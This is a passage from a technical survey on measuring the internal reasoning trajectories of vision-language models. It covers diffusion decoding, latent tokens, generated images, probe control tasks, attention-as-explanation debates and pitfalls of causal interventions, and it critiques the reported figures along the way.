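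Accuracy improved by 4.1 points on MMEvalPro and 9.0 on HallusionBench, so correcting descriptions can help. Some of that gain may come from Claude, because marking a sentence as false gives the model information about the picture that it had not worked out. A control for this would give the model the same verdicts in a list before it starts, then let it write its reasoning without interruption. Marking the same number of randomly chosen sentences would not be enough, because it would not show the model which sentences are wrong.

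## Generation that does not run word by word

Most trajectory measurements assume that a model adds each new token to the end of its text, but some vision-language models work differently. Diffusion models fill in a whole answer over several passes, in no fixed order. Other models generate vectors or pictures between the words.

### Filling in masked positions

A diffusion vision-language model starts with an answer made up entirely of masks, which are placeholders for words. At each pass it predicts a word for every masked position at once, and the software writes some of those predictions into the text. Attention runs in both directions, so a prediction can use words to its right as well as to its left. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DAVET*, write the update as

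$$y_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases} \hat y_{t,i} & \text{if } i \in U_t \\ \text{mask} & \text{if } i \in M_t \setminus U_t \\ y_i^{(t-1)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $M_t$ is the set of positions still masked before pass $t$, $U_t$ is the set that the software fills in this pass, and $\hat y_{t,i}$ is the most probable word for position $i$. A common rule fills the positions with the most confident predictions first.

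Here is a made-up run with four positions and three passes, with the probability of each leading candidate in brackets:

| Pass | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.95), filled | large (0.40) | bus (0.90), filled | waits (0.35) |
| 2 | A | red (0.80), filled | bus | waits (0.45) |
| 3 | A | red | bus | waits (0.85), filled |

The model writes "bus" before "red", although "red" comes first in the sentence. Before it writes any word at position 2, its leading candidate there changes from "large" to "red". The model makes a series of predictions for each position, whereas an ordinary decoder makes one and then writes the word.

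Zhou and colleagues measure such changes as prediction churn, the share of still-masked positions whose leading candidate differs from one pass to the next. In the example, only position 4 stays masked through the first two passes, and its candidate doesn't change, so churn is zero. Churn doesn't include the switch from "large" to "red" because the model filled position 2 in the same pass.

The same team tested when these models need the image. They supplied all the visual tokens for a fixed number of passes and a reduced set for the rest, and varied which passes got the full set. LLaDA-V did best when the full set came in the second or third eighth of the run, and LaViDa did best when it came in the last eighth. The reduced set still covers the whole picture, so the test shows when fine detail matters but not when the model first uses the image.

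*Thinking Diffusion* (2026) found that the diffusion models LaViDa and MMaDA depended little on the image in early passes, yet often wrote their final answer very early. Those answers may depend more on language than on the image. *VIGOR* (2026) treats filling in words too early as a separate cause of hallucination, because those words bias later passes. Its remedy compares predictions with and without the image at every pass to decide which positions to fill first.

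### Before the answer is written

DynaHall, a benchmark that Wang, Yue and colleagues (September 2026) introduced in *Before the Token Commits*, tracks an answer through all the passes. Its 8,000 yes/no questions about photographs cover whether an object is present, how many there are, what it is like and how two objects relate. The correct answer to half of them is "no", and those questions describe something close to the truth, such as a count that is off by one.

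At each pass, the team recorded the leading answer at the answer position and whether the model had written it yet. The table gives percentages for the five models. "Early" means that "yes" already led when 80% of the response was still masked.

| Model | Accuracy | "No" questions answered "yes" | Of those errors, early | Runs ever wrong that ended right | Runs ever right that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
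| MMaDA-Base | 66.2 | 42.5 | 96.5 | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 74.1 | 14.5 | 78.8 | 19.9 | 6.7 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 73.6 | 6.4 | 92.0 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| LLaDA-V | 75.9 | 19.7 | 76.9 | 27.7 | 12.0 |
| Dimple-7B | 81.4 | 19.8 | 91.8 | 22.7 | 4.7 |

Most false "yes" answers were the model's top candidate long before it wrote them. Correct answers also settled early, so early settling is not a sign of error.

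The last two columns are percentages of different totals, which makes later passes look more helpful than they are. Measured against all runs, later passes correct roughly as many answers as they spoil. For MMaDA-Base, about 9% of all runs recovered from a wrong answer and 7% lost a right one. For Lumina-DiMOO, both figures are between 2% and 3%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that early settling is a general property of masked diffusion, but it may have more to do with short answers than with diffusion. The first pass already has the whole image and question, and when the answer is a single word, later passes add little that could change it. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL, an ordinary decoder, also settled at least half of its right answers before writing any reasoning.

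Captions are a better test because they have more words to fill in. In 77.7% of hallucinated mentions, the false object was already the stable leading candidate before the model wrote it, a median of two passes earlier. However, a model that fills confident positions first will settle on many words before writing them, whether they are right or wrong. The same figure for correctly named objects would show whether hallucinations settle unusually early.

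The errors look much like those of models that generate word by word. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, one such model, also did well on object presence and badly on counts and relations. MMaDA-Base answered "yes" for 11.5% of randomly chosen absent objects but for 30.3% of absent objects that often appear in similar scenes, which suggests that its early preference comes partly from language.

The team also tried to change the answer while its position was still masked, by adding a vector to selected attention heads. On a sample of 1,000 questions, MMaDA-Base's false "yes" rate fell from 42.7% to 28.5%, but accuracy rose by only 3.0 points because the model missed more true cases, about 31% instead of 23%. If the team had instead required more confidence for a "yes", the model would have missed 35.4% of true cases at the same false "yes" rate, so the intervention is somewhat better than a stricter threshold.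 To show that timing matters, the team would need to add the same vector at different passes and compare the results.

### Early, late and unsettled answers

Longer answers can change more during generation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed LLaDA-V over 128 passes in *Routing by Reasoning Need* and illustrated three patterns. In early closure, the right answer appears early, but later passes may replace it with a wrong one. In late convergence, the answer becomes reliable only near the end, and in unstable runs it never settles.

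They measure closure as the share of passes in a window $W$ that give the window's most common readable answer $\hat a$:

$$C = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} \mathbf{1}[a_t = \hat a]$$

If nine of ten passes give "B", closure is 0.9, whether or not "B" is right. The controller combines closure with checks on answer format and attention to the image, and with the divergence between an early layer's word predictions and the final layer's. It then keeps the early answer, leaves the run unchanged, or uses settings that support reasoning.

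| Benchmark | 2 positions, 2 passes | 128 positions, 128 passes | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (short visual questions) | 79.56 | 73.41 | 79.96 |
| ScienceQA (questions with images) | 84.28 | 75.31 | 88.60 |
| MME-CoT (reasoning) | 48.72 | 49.57 | 52.42 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that extra passes can spoil an answer that was already finished. Their comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the long setting also gives the model 64 times as much room to write. Answer format may also matter. With 64 positions, accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMStar was 17.19%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many answers were unreadable. Stopping the same 128-position run at different passes would test the effect of extra passes more directly.

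The controller's choices also depend partly on the type of benchmark, because a fixed setting specifies whether a task calls for reasoning. The controller kept the early answer on 76% of MME questions but on none in MME-CoT. On MME, it scored only 0.4 points higher than the two-pass setting. The three patterns are useful descriptions, but these scores are weak evidence that they can be distinguished using the trajectory alone.

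### Feeding vectors back instead of words

In latent visual reasoning, the model still works from left to right, but some of its steps produce no word. During a latent block, the software feeds the final hidden state into the next pass instead of the embedding $E[y_t]$ of a chosen token:

$$\text{word step: } x_{t+1} = E[y_t], \qquad \text{latent step: } x_{t+1} = h_t^{(L)}$$

After perhaps 6 to 12 steps of producing vectors called latent tokens, the model returns to writing text. The latent tokens are meant to hold visual content that is hard to put into words. In training, the model learns to make these tokens match vectors computed from a helper picture, often a crop of the relevant part of the image.

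In May 2026, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues tested four such models in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* They replaced the latent tokens with uninformative ones or skipped them. They also supplied the vectors computed from the correct helper picture. These are the accuracies on VisCoT, a set of questions with marked image regions that three of the models had trained on.

| Model | Its own vectors | From an unrelated picture | All zeros | None | From the correct helper picture |
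|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| LVR | 73 | 73 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| LanteRn, after reinforcement learning | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Monet, before reinforcement learning | 76 | 75 | 41 | 78 | 77 |

Monet's accuracy fell to 41% when its latent vectors were replaced with zeros, but it scored 78% with no latent tokens. The zeros must therefore have disrupted the model in some way other than by removing useful content, so testing only one kind of replacement is not enough. A replacement that doesn't lower accuracy is more informative, because it shows that the model can do as well without its own vectors.

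Across six versions of the models and three benchmarks, no model did significantly better with its own vectors than with every replacement. One benchmark had only 191 questions, so small effects could have gone unnoticed there, but another, VisCoT, had 3,000. Accuracy can also stay the same when some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. The results therefore rule out a large benefit from the latent tokens, but not an influence on individual answers.

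Attention would have been misleading, because in all three models where the team measured it, the words after the latent block attended more to the block when it contained only zeros. For Monet after reinforcement learning, the block's share of attention rose from 1.9% to 7.1%.

### Why the latent tokens did so little

A crop contains only information already in the original image, so using it helps the model little during training. Viveiros and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining LanteRn on images with the relevant region masked. The model reached 75% with vectors from the correct helper picture, compared with 59–61% with uninformative vectors. It can therefore use latent tokens when they supply information missing from the image.

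They then trained the model to rotate Tetris-like shapes, with a picture of the rotated shape as the helper. The model could use vectors from the correct helper picture, reaching 86% accuracy, but it could not produce good ones itself. With its own vectors it scored 33%, about the same as a version trained with dummy tokens (34%). Guessing would give 25%.

The team describes this failure as collapse because the vectors the model produced for different Tetris problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.98. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vectors from the helper pictures had a similarity of 0.90 and still supported 86% accuracy. Vectors can share a large component and still differ in useful ways. The closeness of the 33% and 34% figures is better evidence that the model's own vectors contributed nothing.

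Two later methods try to make answers depend on latent tokens. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) trains the tokens to reflect visual evidence, then replaces one at a time while keeping the others fixed. Answers depended more on the tokens after this training. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) removes the other routes from the image to the answer, so the model can use the image only through the last latent state. However, that state could simply be passing on what the image encoder supplied.

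### Inserting pieces of the picture

Visual content between the words clearly matters in some models. In *Visual Scaffolding* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a version of Qwen3-VL-4B can request visual features while it reasons. A small network then selects features from the image and inserts them into the text as a block that later steps can read. The team trained and tested it on counting objects in crowded scenes and on tracing curves through crossings.

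Replacing every block with features from other places in the same image lowered accuracy from 55.48% to 2.38% on counting and from 59.44% to 2.78% on tracing, even though the original image remained available throughout. Replacing a single block in the middle of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on counting and 41.7 points on tracing, and the drops were the same when the replacements were adjusted to have the same length as the original vectors.

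These drops show that the model depends strongly on the blocks, but they overstate how much the blocks help, because replacing the blocks both removes their help and misleads a model that has learned to rely on them. A control model trained on the same data without inserted features scored 7.38% on counting and 53.06% on tracing. On tracing, the model with wrong blocks did about 50 points worse than this control.

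Shao and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on a change in the words. They changed one block, kept the words up to the next request the same, and compared which features the model selected next. The selection changed in 71 of 96 tracing problems and 55 of 84 counting problems. A text-only record of the run would not show this influence. However, the influence is partly built in, because the network that selects features takes earlier blocks as part of its input.

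### Pictures that the model draws

ThinkMorph draws a new picture partway through its reasoning. In *Sketch, Don't Paint* (November 2026), Lu, Tao and colleagues removed or replaced the picture while keeping the question and the text before it fixed. They call a picture causal if removing it lowers accuracy, harmful if removing it raises accuracy, and decorative if removing it does not change accuracy significantly.

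| Task | Accuracy with picture (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Same answer with and without (%) | Same answer with two separately drawn pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSP (routes through mazes) | 72.2 | 24.2 | 16.8 | 61.2 |
| VisPuzzle (jigsaws) | 71.8 | 71.5 | 96.0 | 96.5 |
| BLINK-Jigsaw | 63.3 | 65.3 | 95.3 | 93.3 |
| MMVP (visual details) | 81.3 | 81.0 | 97.0 | 98.3 |

The maze pictures are causal, and the other three kinds are decorative. The last two columns support this better than accuracy alone could. On the decorative tasks, leaving the picture out changed about as many answers as redrawing it did. ThinkMorph also gave its answer before drawing on 41% of BLINK-Jigsaw questions, and it kept that answer in 98% of those cases.

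On V\*Bench, the pictures were harmful, as leaving them out raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9%. For another model, Bagel-Zebra-CoT, they were causal on the same benchmark, where accuracy was 52.9% with pictures and 40.3% without. The labels therefore describe how pictures affect a particular model on a particular task, not a type of picture. A decorative picture can still affect the answer, since replacing it with random noise lowered MMVP accuracy by 8.3 points, much as zeros disrupted Monet.

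*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect in a model that answers visual puzzles by generating pictures. Removing its intermediate pictures lowered its score from 0.638 to 0.099, while removing the intermediate text lowered it only to 0.533. But a version trained to produce a single picture scored 0.527. As with the inserted blocks, removing something a model was trained to rely on lowers performance far more than never providing it.

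### Watching a picture form

Drawing has its own trajectory, because the model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. ThinkMorph normally takes 49 steps. Lu and colleagues found that an 8-step drawing and a full drawing from the same noise led to the same maze route 65.8% of the time. Two full drawings from different noise agreed about as often (61.2%). They conclude that the plan forms early. But the 8-step drawings come from separate, faster runs, so they don't show what a 49-step run contains after its eighth step.

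*Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) offers a way to look inside a single run. At step $s$, it calculates the finished picture that the model currently predicts from the noisy state $x_s$:

$$\hat x_0 = x_s - \sigma_s\, v_\theta(x_s, s, c)$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the model's output, $\sigma_s$ is the noise level and $c$ is the prompt. Like the logit lens, this turns an unfinished computation into something a person can read. Xu and colleagues applied it to their models and saw several possible routes through a maze early on, which later narrowed to one. They interpret this as exploration, but this kind of training teaches a model to predict the average of all the clean pictures that fit the noisy one. If several routes are still possible, their average shows all of them at once, even if the model never compares them.

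### Which measurements carry over

| Measurement | Diffusion answers | Latent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | needs a record of the masked text at every pass | needs the vectors as well as the words |
| Visual dependence | rerun each recorded pass with a different image | replace the image and latent tokens separately, since both can hold image content |
| Intermediate predictions | available at every masked position | no target word at latent steps |
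| Probes | label each state by pass and position | work as usual |
| Forced answers | read the leading candidate at the answer position | end the latent block early and ask for the answer |

Replay depends most on a fixed order, because it relies on the causal mask to keep earlier states unchanged. In a diffusion model with attention in both directions, filling in "bus" can change the state at every other position, so a pass over the finished sentence gives states that did not occur during generation.

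The difference between lazy and total blocking also disappears if the model recomputes everything at each pass, because once the image is gone, only the words already filled in can carry its content forward. This does not apply to versions that store visual keys and values between passes.

Commitment can still be measured in passes instead of tokens, but each word needs two measurements, one for when its leading candidate stops changing and one for when the model writes it. A word's position in the sentence also no longer shows when it was generated, so a study of late hallucinations would have to separate objects near the end of a caption from objects filled in during the last passes.

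Diffusion models offer a cleaner test than models that generate word by word of whether growing text explains a drop in attention to the image. The number of positions can stay the same from the first pass to the last, so growing text doesn't dilute attention to the image. If the image's share of attention still falls, the model must be weighing the image against the text differently, although masks and words may attract different amounts of attention.

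## What a measurement must show to count as evidence of internal process

Suppose a researcher claims that a model wrote "red" because it had found the bus's colour in the image. Attention weights, probes and forced answers can all serve as evidence for this, but inferring the claim from any of them requires four premises.

| Premise | Evidence for it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure tracks the colour of the bus. | The reading changes with the colour and ignores other changes. | Position, word type or the wording of the prompt produces the same reading. |
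| The colour is present in the model's hidden states. | A probe reads it from new pictures and does much worse on control labels. | The probe learns meaningless labels just as well. |
| The model uses it to choose the word. | Replacing the colour in the hidden state changes the word, and an unrelated change of the same size does not. | The word stays the same, or any disturbance changes it. |
| It does so in undisturbed runs. | The altered states resemble ordinary ones, and natural differences between states predict the word. | The effect appears only with states that the model never produces itself. |

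Evidence for one premise may not establish the others. For example, a probe can decode an answer that the model fails to give. Replaying a text with a different image shows that the prediction depends on the image, but it doesn't show which hidden states carry the information.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe has its own weights, so it may learn a task instead of reading the answer from the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "bus" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on real tags minus the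 accuracy on random ones.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on real tags, but the largest one learned the random tags nearly as well. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because it could have reached much of that score by memorising each word's usual tag. Testing on new sentences does not reveal such memorisation, since most of their words also occur in the training data.

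Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

Later work criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags are unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the control mainly rewards memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control task accuracy dropped substantially when the probe read a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the hidden states, and low selectivity does not prove that a property is absent. As of November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents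 control tasks as the baseline for probes.

For a generation trajectory, the control must also account for position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) show how in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had two text models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, solve 25 tasks step by step, then copied single hidden states from the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They call a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes distinguished the two kinds of state with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

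Earlier states recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes trained on the shuffled labels reached only 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the original scores. But the shuffle does not control for the word or the question, so the probe may still be recognising words that state a result, or easy questions.

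Hallucination probes could use the same control, with the labels shuffled among object words at the same position in different captions. This control would complement the added-value test, which measures how much hidden states improve on a prediction made from the output.

Even a selective probe can mislead if the text already contains the label. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B on problems that ask for the next closing bracket. A probe read the nesting depth from the model's hidden states with 82% accuracy, although the model solved none of the problems. The team concludes that the model represents the problem's structure but doesn't use it. However, each reasoning step states the depth, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the step, so it may only be picking up the number just written.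 Knowing the depth also isn't enough to solve the problem, because the answer depends on the type of bracket.

### Attention as explanation

Attention weights are part of the computation, so a head that gives a patch a large weight reads from it. Researchers disagree about whether large weights identify the inputs responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this in text models that read a passage in both directions and then apply one layer of attention. They argued that if attention explains the output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the output.

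Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with a gradient-based measure of how much the output responds to each word, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. The average rank correlation between attention and the gradient measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but other weights that favoured "was" left the prediction essentially unchanged.

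Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that those alternative weights came from a separate search for each example, not from a trained model. An alternative explanation also doesn't make the original one false. They pointed out that some of the tasks hardly need attention. On one news dataset, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights on every word and 0.964 with learned weights, so a task like this cannot test whether attention explains anything.

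They also trained complete models to give the same predictions with different attention weights. The alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and they usually worked less well in a simpler network. On film reviews, that network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. On medical records about anaemia, however, the scores were 0.931 and 0.932, so this defence of attention does not hold for every dataset.

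*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, which are designed to measure that. This is sound advice for vision-language models too, because their hidden states mix information from many positions. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement between attention and importance, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.84, when the network processed each word separately before attention. An image encoder mixes patches as their main models mixed words, so attention to a patch need not mean attention to that part of the picture. In line with this, *Where To Look?* (2026) found visual tokens that strongly affected the output but often lay outside the object in question.

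Some attention maps pass a causal test. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a component that selects image regions by attention. Masking the most-attended regions lowered accuracy on V\*Bench from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This shows that the selected regions matter, but the result may not carry over to ordinary decoder heads, which do more than select regions.

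A region can also affect the answer without making it correct. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that models often attend to the correct evidence and still answer wrongly. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), a classifier using 11 attention features predicted whether an answer was correct with only 52–55% accuracy. A head's average attention doesn't show how much the model depends on that head, either. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words but were among the least important when researchers removed them.

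### What changes with time

As a text gets longer, many things change besides how the model uses the image. The model spreads its attention over more tokens, so the share on the image falls, and hallucinated objects tend to appear late in the text. Position alone can therefore produce a downward trend in visual attention, or a correlation between low visual attention and hallucination.

Outputs also end at different points, so late steps include only the long ones. Sammani and Deligiannis keep a step in their attention curves if at least 20% of the outputs reach it. The end of such a curve may therefore depend on only a fifth of the outputs, which may have differed from the rest all along. For example, if 80 short outputs have a visual share of 0.30 at every step and 20 long ones have 0.10, the mean falls from 0.26 to 0.10 once the short outputs end, even though no output's share changes.

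| Step | Short outputs still running | Long outputs still running | Average visual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 40 | 20 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 150 | 0 | 20 | 0.10 |

At step 100, the average is (10 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.10) / 30 = 0.17. The average falls by more than half from start to finish, although the share doesn't change in any output. The 20% rule would keep the whole curve, since 20 of the 100 outputs reach step 150. Averaging only those 20 from the beginning would give a flat line at 0.10. That line describes only long outputs, so it is better to plot a separate curve for each range of lengths.

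The kind of word also changes from step to step, so an average at each step partly measures how many object words are left. Comparing words with the same role, as in the fruit task, avoids this.

Putting all runs on a scale from 0% to 100% of their length causes a different problem. If models stop using the image at token 50, the change comes halfway through a 100-token output but only 5% of the way through a 1,000-token one. The average would show image use declining gradually even though it dropped abruptly in every run.

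Percentages can also make different results look alike. Ye and colleagues looked for the reasoning step whose corruption most reduced a model's confidence in its answer, and they report that it consistently comes 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. But based on the chain lengths they list, it is step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, 9 or 11 of 12 in the bracket problems, and 11 or 16 of 16 in logic. These positions range from 63% to 100%, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task fall between 70% and 85%.

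Sorting runs by outcome builds a difference into the curves, as it did for the confidence curves of right and wrong answers. Keeping only correct runs, as Ye and colleagues did, leaves out runs in which the reasoning may have worked differently. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) selected runs more fairly. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter text model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect reasoning text, which holds difficulty constant within each pair.

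### How interventions mislead

An intervention can show that a state affects the output, but the altered state may be one the model never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's ordinary states lie within a distance of 1 from the centre, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each number occurs in an ordinary state.

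They found such divergence with three common methods. It is harmless to a claim about the output if the later layers ignore it. For a layer with weights $W$, this means that a change $v$ to the state $h$ has no effect:

$$W(h+v) = Wh$$

An altered state is harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary states leave inactive, because the output can then appear to confirm a hypothesis that is false for normal runs. Grant and colleagues show this only in synthetic examples, so it is unclear how often it happens in large models. They partially remedy the problem by training the intervention with a penalty that keeps altered states close to natural ones.

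Unusual inputs, such as the swapped pictures in VisualSwap, raise the same concern.

Some interventions also do something other than what their name suggests. To cut off heads that supposedly rely on the system instructions, *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (Yu et al.) subtracts a large constant from all of a head's attention scores. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The method works through rounding, as the paper acknowledges. If the constant were 10,000, for example, neighbouring FP16 numbers would be 8 apart, so rounding would erase most differences and the head would attend almost evenly to all tokens. If most of those tokens were visual, the image would get most of the head's attention. Any improvement could come from this instead of from blocking the instructions.

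*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) usefully verified that its intervention had moved 16–24% of the attention before testing whether a text model's behaviour changed.

An intervention can also understate the importance of information that has another route to the output. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) studied pairs of inputs that lead a vision-language model to different safety verdicts. Preventing the final token from attending to any visual token, in every layer, preserved at least 92% of the difference between the verdicts. But preventing the text after the image from attending to the visual tokens preserved only 24–56%, because the final token was getting the image information through that text.

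*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) counts both direct contributions and those that pass through earlier generated words. Sammani and Deligiannis found that some outputs became longer after they removed the image, and suggest that the model may write more to make up for the lost information.

Finally, a large effect on scores need not change any answers. Ye and colleagues measure the lead $m$ of the correct answer over the best wrong one, and the lead $m'$ after they corrupt a step. The effect in percent is

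$$100 \cdot \frac{m - m'}{|m|}$$

When the model starts out preferring the correct answer, only an effect above 100% can change that preference. A fall in the correct answer's lead from 4 to 2 is a 50% effect and leaves the answer the same, while a fall from 0.2 to −0.1 is a 150% effect and changes it. Gemma-2-9B's average effect of 61.5% on arithmetic therefore does not show how many answers would change. Counting changed answers misses large shifts that stop just short of a change, so researchers should report both the average effect and the number of changed answers.

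### Better evidence from interventions

A matched donor state differs from the donor of interest only in the property being tested. For each reasoning text, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the recovering states and the failed states separately. They turned the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt towards one average or the other without changing its length. Turning it towards the recovering average raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46% to 80%, while the failed average lowered accuracy to 9%. Both averages come from the same text and layer, so disturbing the state can't by itself explain the difference.

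They also varied the dose. With $\hat z$ as the direction of the original state, $\hat v$ as the target direction and $\theta$ as the angle between them, the new state is

$$z' = \|z\|\,\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)\,\hat z + \sin(t\theta)\,\hat v}{\sin\theta}$$

At $t = 0$ the state is unchanged, and at $t = 1$ it points at the target. The target here is the recovering average minus half the failed average, which worked slightly better than the recovering average alone.

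| Accuracy (%) | $t=0$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 46 | 54 | 71 | 85 | 85 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52 | 56 | 67 | 86 | 86 | 84 |

Accuracy rises with the dose and falls slightly once the state passes the target. In a separate test, inserting the target at half to four times its normal length gave 83–87% accuracy, so the direction matters far more than the length. Turning the state fully towards the recovering average at every generated token, instead of once before the first, lowered accuracy to 6%, so timing matters too.

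These results are good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but not that the models use it in ordinary runs. Mehrafarin and Konstas sorted the states by comparing the resulting answers with the correct ones, so the direction contains information the model may never have had. On a question whose correct answer is "yes", any state that pushes the model towards "yes" counts as recovering. A first attempt to predict the direction from the prompt alone gave accuracy no better than direct answers.

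Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have different weaknesses. Bogdan and colleagues measured the influence of one sentence on later ones in two ways. They blocked all attention to the sentence, which puts the model in an unusual state. They also had the model write 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, which leaves the model's states natural but mixes direct and indirect effects. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The team considers this substantial given how much the methods differ, but it is weak support for a claim about any particular pair of sentences.

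Disagreement between measures can also be informative. In one problem, a model was heading for the answer "20 bits" until a sentence began a conversion that led to the correct answer, 19. Continuations became much more accurate at that sentence, but forced answers did not, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Continuations, unlike forced answers, show where the reasoning is likely to end.

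### Which models the evidence covers

Most of these methods need access to a model's internals, so researchers usually apply them to models whose weights anyone can download. Many have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Cost is probably another reason for the small sizes, since Mehrafarin and Konstas used about 8,000 GPU hours on two models.

Sammani and Deligiannis, however, removed visual tokens from models with up to 38 billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues measured attention in one with 235 billion. Results from small models may not carry over to models this large. Sammani and Deligiannis found that the strongest attention to the image in any head tended to increase with model size.

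Outside researchers studying closed models mostly have to change the input and observe the output, as Asadi and colleagues did by removing images. They can also study an open model instead, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when that can work. The companies that build closed models can apply the internal methods themselves.
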